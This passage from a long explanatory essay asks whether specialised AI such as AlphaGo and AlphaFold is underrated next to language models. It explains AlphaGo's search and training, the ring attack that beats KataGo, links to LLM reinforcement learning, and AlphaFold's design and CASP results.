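A mixed group can be neglected, so people could underrate "non-LLM AI" even if it isn't a real category. English-speaking readers, for example, may ignore both Japanese and Portuguese novels, though the two have little in common. The overlap in chips and staff even supports the claim that other AI is underrated, because a chip that is training a chatbot can't train a protein model at the same time. Shared ideas weaken that claim, since a better transformer may help both. The category argument is most useful as a warning against lumping things together, since someone could be right that the world neglects weather models and wrong about protein models.

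### Whether AI in biology is overrated

Some critics go further and say that specialised AI in biology has had too much credit. Derek Lowe, a drug-discovery chemist and blogger, has argued along these lines. They reason that finding a protein's structure is one step in a long process, and speeding it up helps much only if it was the slow step. If a drug takes twelve years to develop and one of those years goes on working out a structure, a program that did this instantly would still leave eleven years of work. In that case, anyone who expected AlphaFold to lead quickly to cures would have expected too much.

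AlphaFold's limits as a scientific tool support the same view. Fudan University's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* notes that such tools struggle with proteins that change shape and can't model proteins inside cells. It quotes the scientist Paul Adams as saying, "AlphaFold changed everything and nothing." The Oxford Scientist's *Advances in computational biology celebrated by the Nobel Prize for Chemistry* (2024) observed that AlphaFold's full effect on discovery was still unknown when the prize was awarded, so the prize doesn't settle the matter.

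The twelve-year example, though, leaves out failed candidates, which account for most of the cost of drug development. A structure that helps chemists avoid a bad idea could therefore save far more than a year. Biology also has aims besides new drugs. The Oxford Scientist describes how Martin Beck's laboratory combined AlphaFold with experiments to extend its model of the nuclear pore complex, the very large gateway into a cell's nucleus, from 30 to 60 per cent of the complex. And it may be too early to judge. Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, one of AlphaFold's researchers, told VentureBeat that she hoped to see more real-world applications over the next 10 to 20 years.

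### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

- Whether interest in AlphaGo and AlphaFold lasted, or faded soon after the match and the prizes.
- Whether the LLM boom took money, chips and researchers away from specialised systems, or brought more of them into AI as a whole.
- How much LLMs owe to the methods behind AlphaGo.
- Whether protein structures were a major bottleneck in medicine, and how much time or how many failures AlphaFold has saved.
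- Whether general models can now do the work of specialised systems, or still need to call on them as tools.
- Whether systems that learn from experience do better when they start from human text or without it.
- Whether AlphaGo and AlphaFold are typical of specialised AI, or two unusually good results on unusually suitable problems.

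## How AlphaGo worked and what language models took from it

AlphaGo combined a few existing methods on a scale that nobody had tried in Go. In a documentary about the match, one of its engineers calls it "really a very, very simple program", and Dean, who teaches AlphaGo at Cornell, broadly agrees. LLM developers now use some of the same methods, though they didn't necessarily get them from AlphaGo.

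### Why brute force fails at Go

In principle a computer can play Go perfectly. It would list every move, every reply to each move and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards, assuming that both players always choose their best option. Computers have solved tic-tac-toe and checkers. But a Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible sequences, too many for any computer to list. Chess, with about 35 moves per turn over 80 turns, has around 10^123, which is also too many.

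Chess programs got round this by looking only some way ahead and then scoring the position with a formula that, for example, counts a queen as nine pawns. In Go, all the stones are identical, and whether a group is safe can depend on stones on the far side of the board. Silver and colleagues recall in their 2016 paper that researchers had thought a good scoring formula for Go was out of reach.

From the 2000s, Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search instead. They played many quick simulated games from the current position and favoured the moves that tended to win. This got them to the level of a strong amateur, where they stayed for years, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that they did better on a small 9-by-9 board, where some won games against professionals. That fits Dean's view that, technically, "the only problem with Go is scale".

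### Training the networks

AlphaGo's policy network reduces the number of moves the program has to consider, and its value network reduces how far ahead it has to look.

Silver and colleagues began by training the policy network to imitate human players. The network receives the board as a 19-by-19 image, with extra information such as how many empty points are next to each group of stones, and outputs a probability for every legal move. It was trained on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online server. On positions it hadn't seen, it predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system.

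They then made a copy of this network and improved it through self-play. The copy played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, which took one day on 50 graphics chips. After each batch of games, training changed the network's weights according to this rule:

change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(a | s)

Here p(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to move a in position s, and z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a win, every move the network made in the game becomes more likely, and after a loss every move it made becomes less likely. This is crude, because players often win games in which they made terrible moves, but over a million games such moves turn up more often in losses. The improved network beat the imitating one in more than 80 per cent of their games. It also won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, the strongest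 open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network didn't look ahead.

The value network, which estimates who will win from a position, was harder to train. When the team used whole human games, successive positions differed by a single stone but shared the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on games from its training data and 0.37 on new ones. The team fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

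One evaluation by the trained value network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out 100 times with the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computing. Eric Jang, whose background is in neural networks for robots, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had always been puzzled by how a network of about ten layers can substitute for such a deep search.

### How the search chooses a move

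During a game, AlphaGo repeatedly explores a tree of possible continuations. Each time, it starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest Q + u at every step until it reaches a position it hasn't explored yet.

Q is the average result of all earlier passes through that move, between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The bonus u steers the search towards moves that look promising but have had few visits:

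u = c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

P, the prior, is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, and N is the number of times the search has visited it. The constant c controls how much the search explores, and DeepMind set it to 5 for AlphaGo's first match against a professional.

Suppose there are only two sensible moves, and the search has made 100 passes so far:

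| Move | P | N | Q | u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the usual move | 0.60 | 90 | 0.10 | 5 × 0.60 × 10 / 91 = 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B, an unusual move | 0.04 | 10 | 0.30 | 5 × 0.04 × 10 / 11 = 0.18 | 0.48 |

The next pass follows B, even though the policy network gives A 15 times the probability. At the end of the pass, AlphaGo evaluates the new position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, say −0.6, and a much smaller and faster policy plays the game out to the end. Suppose it loses, which counts as −1. AlphaGo averages the two to get −0.8 and adds this to B's record. B's Q drops from 0.30 to 0.20 and its total to 0.37, so the next pass goes back to A.

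When its time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. A high average from only a few visits might be luck.

Silver and colleagues also removed parts of the program to see how much each one mattered. They measured each version's strength in Elo ratings, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 per cent of games. The policy network without any search scored 1,517, and the search without either network scored 1,457. With all its parts, the program scored 2,890.

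The network trained further through self-play was worse at suggesting moves for the search than the one trained only to imitate people. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the network to favor a single best move. So in the finished program, self-play mattered mainly through the value network, and the candidate moves came from the network trained to imitate people.

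### The matches

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it played Fan Hui, the European champion, in DeepMind's first test against a professional. AlphaGo won all five formal games, played with an hour each plus overtime, but only three of the five informal games, which were much faster. Fan had chosen the time limits, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

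Five months later in Seoul, Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, faced a stronger version of AlphaGo than Fan had, so the games against Fan were an outdated guide to its chances. DeepMind had enlarged the networks and trained the value network on better games, and in later tests it rated the new version about 600 Elo points higher.

In the second game AlphaGo played move 37, which almost all the commentators said no human would play. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative.

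The bonus formula helps explain how a program trained on human games could find such a move. The policy network gave the move a prior of about 1 in 10,000. If c was still 5, an unvisited move with that prior has a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 passes and 0.5 after a million. A long enough search will therefore try even a move that people almost never play, and the move's results then count for more and more.

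Lee won the fourth game with a surprise of his own, move 78, which wedged a white stone between two black ones. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), David Silver cancelled the team's plans for the next day to look for a bug, but they found none. Team member Ioannis Antonoglou said the "bug" was Lee's ingenious move. The selection rule is a likely reason for the failure, because the search also uses the policy network to guess the opponent's replies and so may spend very little time on a strong reply that few people would think of.

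### Learning without human games

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. It has a single network, which outputs both move probabilities p and an estimate v of who will win. Training repeats a loop:

1. The program plays against itself, with a search of 1,600 passes before every move.
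2. For each position, it records π, the share of visits that each move received in the search, and z, the eventual result.
3. Training adjusts the network to minimise (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. This pulls v towards the real result and p towards the moves that the search preferred.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which makes them stronger too.

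The original AlphaGo used search only after its networks had finished training. AlphaGo Zero used search to produce the training targets. Because the search looked ahead, it usually found better moves than the network's initial choice, and the network learned to predict those moves.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, under the same time limits as in Seoul. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

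Judging by the ratings, human games held AlphaGo back less than the 100–0 score might suggest. The Seoul version scored 3,739, Master 4,858 and the larger AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master started from human games but used AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning method, and it already had more than three-quarters of the improvement. The new network design accounts for a lot of this, since two changes to it each added around 600 points in separate tests. Starting from human games may well have held Master back somewhat, but Master also kept some hand-made features, so the games don't explain all of the remaining 327 points. This makes Go a weaker example for Richard Sutton's view that starting from human knowledge is a trap.

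AlphaGo Zero found things that people hadn't. It rediscovered many joseki, the standard sequences that players have worked out for the corners of the board. Silver recounts in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Yet it was slow to learn ladders, a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early.

It also had more help than its name suggests, because DeepMind gave it the exact rules. It could therefore work out the result of any move and score any finished game without error.

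DeepMind then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the resulting program, AlphaZero, examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won their 100-game match without losing a game.

### How amateurs can beat superhuman programs

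Go programs trained in this way have a serious weakness, which took researchers years to find. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published an attack on KataGo, a free program that learned largely through self-play and is much stronger than any professional. They had trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Ordinary amateurs can beat the attacking program.

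The attack works by getting KataGo to form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond until it's too late to save it. People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

A plausible explanation is that self-play trains a program only on positions from its own games. Good players rarely build large rings, so the network had little chance to learn to judge them. Searching further ahead doesn't fully solve this, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

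Fixing the weakness has been hard. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024 several of the same researchers tested that defence, along with repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a switch to a transformer-based network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the ring.

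"Superhuman" therefore meant superhuman against opponents who play more or less normally. Someone who saw AlphaGo win in 2016 and expected similar systems to be reliable everywhere would have overrated how much progress to expect from them.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, also won a series against KataGo in July 2026. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat it, which overlooks Pelrine's wins. Top programs often give people a head start of several stones, so a series win is weak evidence of relative strength unless the terms of the match are known.

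### Imitation, then reinforcement

AlphaGo learned to imitate human moves and then reinforced the moves that led to wins. The leading LLMs are now trained in a similar sequence, first learning to predict human text, which is a kind of imitation, and then doing reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the result. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes the whole history of LLM training as imitation followed by reinforcement, and expects robotics to follow the same sequence.

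The second step became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Much of their score in training depended on whether the answer was right, rather than on people's preferences, as with the first ChatGPT. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says this kind of training became a standard major stage during 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Suppose a model attempts the same mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. If each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the two correct attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and everything in the six wrong attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. DeepSeek's method works roughly like this, with some extra scaling. AlphaGo's developers similarly subtracted the value network's prediction from the result in their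 second round of training, so an expected win led to a smaller update than a surprising one.

Karpathy writes that models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches without being shown how. Their reward depends on the result, as it did in the training that led AlphaGo to move 37.

AlphaGo's self-play and LLM training share an algorithm, REINFORCE, which is the weight-change rule given above. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) bases its account of LLM training on REINFORCE, with the prompt in place of the board position and the answer in place of the move. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert mentions AlphaGo as an example of a different family of algorithms, which learn from stored experience. The 2016 paper contradicts this, so AlphaGo is closer to modern LLM training than his remark implies.

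But REINFORCE dates from 1992, and AlphaGo's developers took it from the existing literature. OpenAI researchers developed PPO, the other main reinforcement learning algorithm for LLMs. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, notes that variants of PPO are still in heavy use a decade later. LLM developers would have had both algorithms without AlphaGo. AlphaGo gave them a famous demonstration that imitation followed by reinforcement could take a system past the best humans, and probably some people who had seen the work firsthand. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, had already co-founded OpenAI when it appeared.

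Hassabis says that Gemini uses techniques from AlphaGo, and the overlap makes this believable. But a shared technique doesn't show that one system got it from the other, especially when the technique is older than both.

### Did people underrate AlphaGo's methods?

A timeline of reinforcement learning (RL) from the newsletter Interconnects shows a slowdown after the big game-playing projects and lists "doubt of RL" under 2023. The next entry is o1, in 2024. If this is a fair summary, many researchers expected too little of RL just before it became central to the most advanced LLMs. The timeline is one of the better pieces of evidence that people underrated how much progress AlphaGo's methods would bring.

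The doubters had a point, though, because outside games, reinforcement learning seems to have needed LLMs as a base. *The Second Half* argues that the recipe that finally worked also required pretraining on language, a great deal of data and computing, and the idea of letting models reason and act. A program that plays Go at random wins about half its games against another random player, so it can learn from its first games. But a model that writes random text will almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose name recalls AlphaGo Zero, skipped imitating worked examples of reasoning, but it still started from a model trained on huge amounts of human text.

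Since then LLM developers have spent heavily on reinforcement learning. By Lambert's figures, it took about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as pretraining for R1, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model from October 2026. Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, grew from 5 to 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026. Chip-hours exaggerate the change somewhat, because chips do less calculation per hour while a model is generating attempts. Even so, it's hard to argue that investors are neglecting AlphaGo's approach to learning. They may still be neglecting specialised systems, since nearly all of this reinforcement learning is used to train general models.

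### What reasoning models left out

Most LLMs don't use explicit tree search. An LLM picks each piece of text from a vocabulary of around 100,000, so an answer of 1,000 pieces has about 10^5,000 possible versions, far more than the 10^360 move sequences in Go. DeepSeek's team tried an AlphaGo-style search while developing R1 and reported that it didn't scale well. When they limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre answers, and they struggled to train a value network that could score unfinished answers. Reasoning models instead write one long chain of reasoning, in which they can backtrack from a mistake and try another approach.

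The evidence from Go partly supports Thore Graepel's complaint that LLMs lack a separate search. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. But even without search, it was rated almost as high as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which did use search. Through training, the network had learned much of what search can find, and something similar could happen in LLMs.

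LLMs also lack an exact simulator for most of what people ask them to do, whereas AlphaGo could calculate the consequences of any move. For mathematics and programming, developers have answer keys, software tests and proof checkers like the one AlphaProof used. Lambert estimates that current training uses around a million environments, or practice settings. AlphaGo's method is harder to apply to legal arguments or career advice, because no program can reliably check whether they are good.

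Self-play is also largely missing from language model training. A Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, but a mathematics problem doesn't get harder as the model improves. Once a model gets all eight attempts right, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing more from that problem, so developers have to keep finding harder ones.

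## How AlphaFold works and what it solved

AlphaFold 2 learned mostly from protein structures that biologists had already measured, rather than from self-play. How it uses those structures affects how separate it is from language models and how much further the approach can go.

### Why protein shapes are hard to find

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. A cell builds the chain from the instructions in a gene, and the chain folds into a particular shape, usually within seconds. The shape largely determines what the protein can do. An enzyme, for example, has a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on, and many drugs work by blocking a pocket like this.

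An experiment in 1961 showed that a protein's sequence of residues determines its shape, with some important exceptions. In principle, then, a computer could work out the shape from the sequence, but there are too many possible shapes to try them all. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) cites a calculation that a chain of 100 residues would need about 10^52 years to fold if it tried shapes at random. Real proteins don't fold that way, but simulating how they do fold, atom by atom, has only worked for small proteins of roughly 10 to 80 residues.

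Biologists can also measure the shape. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and reconstruct the positions of the atoms from the pattern the X-rays make. Any of these steps can fail. Reading a protein's sequence from its gene is quicker and cheaper, so the number of known sequences has grown much faster than the number of known structures. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, found that decades of experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the residues in human proteins.

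### How CASP scores a prediction

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but some may have already known the structures they claimed to predict. John Moult and others started CASP in 1994 to rule this out. Teams submit their predictions before the experimental structures are published, so they can't look up the answers, and the independent assessors who score the predictions don't know which team made which. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who recount this history in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, were members of the team that assessed the 2020 round.

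CASP's main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one as closely as it can and measures how far each residue's central carbon atom is from its true position. It then calculates the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å), and the score is the average of those four percentages. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.

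Suppose a protein has 200 residues:

| Distance from true position | Residues within it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Å | 100 | 50% |
| 2 Å | 150 | 75% |
| 4 Å | 180 | 90% |
| 8 Å | 190 | 95% |

The GDT is (50 + 75 + 90 + 95) / 4 = 77.5. The score would be the same whether the ten worst residues were 9 Å or 90 Å away, so a loose end pointing the wrong way only slightly lowers the score of a mostly correct prediction.

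As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues say a largely random structure scores around 20 and one with the right overall fold scores around 50. Above 80, the details become increasingly accurate, and above 95 the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data. Scores hardly improved between 2002 and 2016. On the hardest proteins, the best median score in 2016 was about 40, and the first AlphaFold raised it to 58.9 in 2018.

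### From related sequences to a structure

AlphaFold 2 gets its most important clue from evolution. For example, a negatively charged residue 20 might touch a positively charged residue 85 in the folded protein, so that the two attract. A mutation that made residue 20 positive would push them apart and might ruin the protein, unless residue 85 became negative. Over millions of years, the versions that survive tend to have both changes or neither. So if two positions keep changing together across many species, they are probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

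Biologists had this idea long before AlphaFold, but two positions can also change together for other reasons, such as both touching a third. From around 2010, researchers got much better at separating direct contacts from indirect ones by analysing all the pairs at once. Earlier neural networks, including the first AlphaFold, received a statistical summary of these patterns, while AlphaFold 2 takes in the sequences themselves and learns which patterns matter.

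Given a new protein, the program searches databases for related sequences, including ones from microbes in soil and seawater, and lines them up in a table with one row per sequence and one column per residue. It also looks for measured structures of related proteins to use as templates, though it can work without them.

The next part of the program, the Evoformer, works on this table and on a second one that has a cell for every pair of residues. Each cell holds numbers that describe how the two residues relate, from which the network can estimate a likely distance between them. In each of its 48 blocks, the Evoformer uses each table to update the other. Patterns in the sequences change the estimates for the pairs, and those estimates change which parts of the sequences get the most weight.

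The distances also have to fit together. If residue A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A can't be 20 Å from C. So the Evoformer updates its representation of each pair of residues using the other two sides of the triangles containing that pair. This makes consistent distances much easier to learn, though it doesn't guarantee them.

The structure module then turns the result into coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and starts with all the pieces at the same point. It shifts and turns them step by step, using a form of attention that gives the same result however the whole protein is rotated. A real protein is an unbroken chain, but the module allows breaks in the chain during this process so that it can correct one part without moving all the others.

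Finally, the whole network runs again with its own output as an extra input, which DeepMind calls recycling. Jumper and colleagues extracted a structure after each of the 48 blocks in each of four passes, which gave them 192 successive structures per prediction. For one protein in the 2020 test, the network had the right structure within the first few blocks. For Orf8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging large parts until almost the end.

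AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every residue. Jumper and colleagues compared the average score with the real accuracy for 10,795 protein chains not used in training. The two matched closely on average, with a score of 90 corresponding to a real accuracy of about 89. The correlation was 0.76, so the score can be well off for an individual protein. Even so, a biologist who sees low confidence in one region knows to check it by experiment.

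### What training took

During training, the program lines up the predicted structure with the measured one at each residue in turn, and each time measures how far every atom is from where it should be. A protein with 300 residues and 2,400 atoms therefore gives 720,000 distances, and training adjusts the network to make them smaller. This method also detects when a prediction is a mirror image of the real structure. Comparing only the distances within each structure would miss that error, because mirror images have the same internal distances, like a left and a right glove.

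The measured structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with about 175,000 entries in 2021. To get more examples, DeepMind used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences and kept the confident predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from those predictions and a quarter from the archive. This considerably improved accuracy, although the network that predicted the added structures had itself been trained on the archive.

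The main training run took about a week on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, and fine-tuning took about four more days, for a total of roughly 34,000 core-hours. The full total was higher, even before counting failed experiments, because the final system used five trained models and DeepMind had also trained an earlier one to produce the extra examples. It was still very little computing by the standards of a leading LLM. Running the trained network also takes little computing, about a minute on one graphics chip for a protein of 384 residues.

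### The 2020 result

AlphaFold 2's median GDT at CASP14 was 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest proteins. Its median error was 0.96 Å for the protein's main chain, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. With all atoms included, it was 1.5 Å, compared with 3.5 Å. For every group, these errors exclude the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues in each protein.

AlphaFold was also accurate outside the competition, with a median error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relative in the training data. This error is somewhat larger than the one in CASP, which isn't surprising because these were whole chains, while CASP mostly scored separate sections of proteins.

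Some of the assessors were suspicious at first. Lupas and colleagues recall one assessor remarking that the unnamed group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data for a protein from a single-celled organism, but had failed for almost ten years to work out the structure from it. The laboratory entered the protein as an extra test, since nobody could cheat by looking up a structure that hadn't been solved. AlphaFold 2's prediction was accurate enough for the laboratory to solve the structure readily.

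That case also shows why the extra GDT points matter. AlphaFold 2 scored around 80 on the protein, and the next best groups scored around 55. Those groups' predictions had the right overall fold but too many local errors to help much with the X-ray data.

AlphaFold 2 did badly on about five of the roughly 100 targets, with scores below 70. Bouatta and colleagues note that three of these were parts of larger complexes, where a protein's shape can depend on its neighbours. For the other two, the experimenters used nuclear magnetic resonance, which may give less accurate structures than crystallography, so some of the error could be in the measurements.

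### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 2 handled only proteins. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions, and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 also covers residues that a cell has chemically modified, for instance by attaching a sugar.

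To do this, DeepMind replaced the structure module with a diffusion model. In training, the program adds random noise to the real positions of the atoms, and the network learns to recover them. It learns how neighbouring atoms bond from examples with a little noise, and the overall shape from examples with a lot. To make a prediction, it starts from a random cloud of atoms and repeatedly removes noise until a structure is left.

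This allowed DeepMind to drop much of the geometry built into AlphaFold 2. The new model doesn't treat residues as rigid pieces, has no special machinery for rotations, and needs no penalties for impossible bonds. Its developers had found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module had only a modest effect on accuracy. They also cut the processing of related sequences to four simple blocks. Within four years, a simpler and more general method had replaced part of AlphaFold 2's design, as Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" would suggest, although DeepMind kept the triangle updates.

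AlphaFold 3 also beat most of the tools that other researchers had built for just one type of molecule. On 428 structures of small molecules attached to proteins, it did much better than standard docking programs, even though those programs received information from the real structure and AlphaFold 3 didn't. The exception was RNA, where it did worse than the best entry from human experts in the 2022 CASP.

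The new design has drawbacks. A diffusion model tends to produce plausible-looking structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. DeepMind reduced this problem by also training the model on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, in which such parts look like loose loops. On the small-molecule test, 4.4 per cent of AlphaFold 3's predictions contained a mirror-image error. AlphaFold 3 also predicts a single static shape where a protein may have several. Cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs target, is open when nothing is attached to it and closed when a drug binds, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases.

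### How close AlphaFold is to a language model

AlphaFold 2 and ChatGPT both use the attention mechanism, which AlphaFold 2 applies to amino acid residues instead of words. Researchers first developed attention for machine translation, as Bouatta and colleagues explain, so language researchers deserve some of the credit for AlphaFold. This weakens the idea that language research only takes resources from the rest of AI, but it doesn't show whether the much larger spending on chatbots since 2022 has helped in the same way.

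One of AlphaFold 2's training tasks also comes from language models. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in hidden words. AlphaFold 2's training similarly hides or changes random residues in the table of related sequences, and the network has to restore them. Suppose residue 20 is hidden in one species' sequence and residue 85 is negatively charged. A network that has learned the link between the two positions will predict that residue 20 is positively charged. It can learn such links without developers specifying which statistic to calculate.

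But this is a side task. AlphaFold 2 learns mainly from measured structures, and it outputs coordinates that can be compared with an experiment. DeepMind also built in facts about three-dimensional space that a language model doesn't need. Lupas and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold 2 succeeded partly because it removed human bias, which seems to conflict with so much built-in geometry. I think both descriptions are partly right. DeepMind built in the geometry but left most of the chemistry for the network to learn. For example, AlphaFold 2 places hydrogen bonds well without a formula for scoring them.

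Like LLMs, AlphaFold 2 depends on a huge amount of work by other people, including protein sequences as well as structures. When DeepMind removed two large sequence databases, the average GDT on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points, and a few proteins lost more than 20. Accuracy also drops substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences. LLM agents that write their own code seem to have a similar weakness. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that they predict structures reasonably well with access to databases and much worse without it.

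Researchers have applied the same kinds of network to RNA, with far fewer known structures to learn from, and the results are poor. RNA structure may also be harder to predict, so this comparison doesn't prove that data made the difference.

### What "largely solved" covers

When Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" the problem, he was talking about single protein chains. He also told the conference "This is not an end but a beginning", according to the Quanta Magazine article that Fudan University reposted. Lupas and colleagues add that the protein must have a stable fold and the program needs access to the databases. A correct prediction also doesn't explain how a protein gets to its final shape. Bouatta and colleagues compare AlphaFold 2 to a powerful new experimental technique, which shows biologists the structure without explaining the reasons for it.

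Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved enormously at the 2022 CASP, after teams adapted AlphaFold 2 to them. Progress had slowed by the 2024 round, and the organisers' overview of that round, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), concludes that "things seem to have stalled". The figure below for complexes comes from the more detailed *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

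| Problem | Result at CASP16, in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | For most, about as close to the experiment as measurement error allows; most of the weaker results were for proteins of 500 residues or more |
| Protein complexes | Leading groups predicted slightly more than half to high accuracy |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | Even the most successful group did poorly on three of eight |
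| RNA with no similar known structure | Almost all predictions were poor, and deep learning was no better than older methods |
| Where a small molecule sits on a protein | AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 Å, so about half its predictions were good enough for a chemist to use |
| How strongly a small molecule binds | Poor, with a rank correlation of 0.42 |
| Molecules with several shapes | Accurate structures of previously unknown shapes for one of ten targets |

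Calling the problem "solved" obscures how much the results vary. The small-molecule results may even overstate accuracy, because most of the proteins were well-known drug targets and the public archive already contained similar compounds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate study in which accuracy fell sharply for new kinds of complex.

I find the result for binding strength the most telling. A rank correlation of 0.42 means that the program would put two compounds in the right order about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The organisers then gave the teams the real structures of the complexes, and the predictions didn't improve. So even perfect structure predictions from AlphaFold wouldn't have been enough to solve this problem, which matters a great deal in drug design.

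AlphaFold 3 came out during the 2024 round and was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 overall. Some of the best results on antibodies and RNA came from groups that combined AlphaFold with older, physics-based methods. This suggests that general methods don't always perform best, at least where data are scarce.

The organisers still expect progress, partly because more data are coming. OpenBind, a British project, aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins and small molecules within five years. By contrast, the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. If data are the main constraint, predictions of where drugs attach should improve well before predictions of RNA structure.

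Predictions for antibodies have probably improved since AlphaFold 3. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* (2026) reports that three newer models, ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, clearly beat AlphaFold 3's published results on antibody tests. Tamarind Bio has an interest in this result because it sells access to such models, but it also reports that many earlier claims to have beaten AlphaFold 3 failed under independent testing. ESMFold2's developers have also used it to produce an open atlas of predicted structures that goes far beyond AlphaFold's database (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

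Moult and the other organisers of CASP17, held in 2026, described a "performance plateau" and chose its categories to encourage research in areas where prediction was still weak, including antibodies, RNA, small molecules and protein motion (CASP, 2026).

On the same day, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects the best of the structures they predict. Xinhua gives rankings but no accuracy scores. A team can finish first without matching experimental structures much more closely than earlier systems did, so the report doesn't show whether the plateau has ended.

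## How the public, governments and researchers reacted

AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol had live commentary and a result at the end of each game, so people could follow it like a sport. AlphaFold's biggest success was a set of scores at a conference for specialists. Even without chatbots, the public would probably have paid much more attention to AlphaGo than to AlphaFold.

### The audience for AlphaGo

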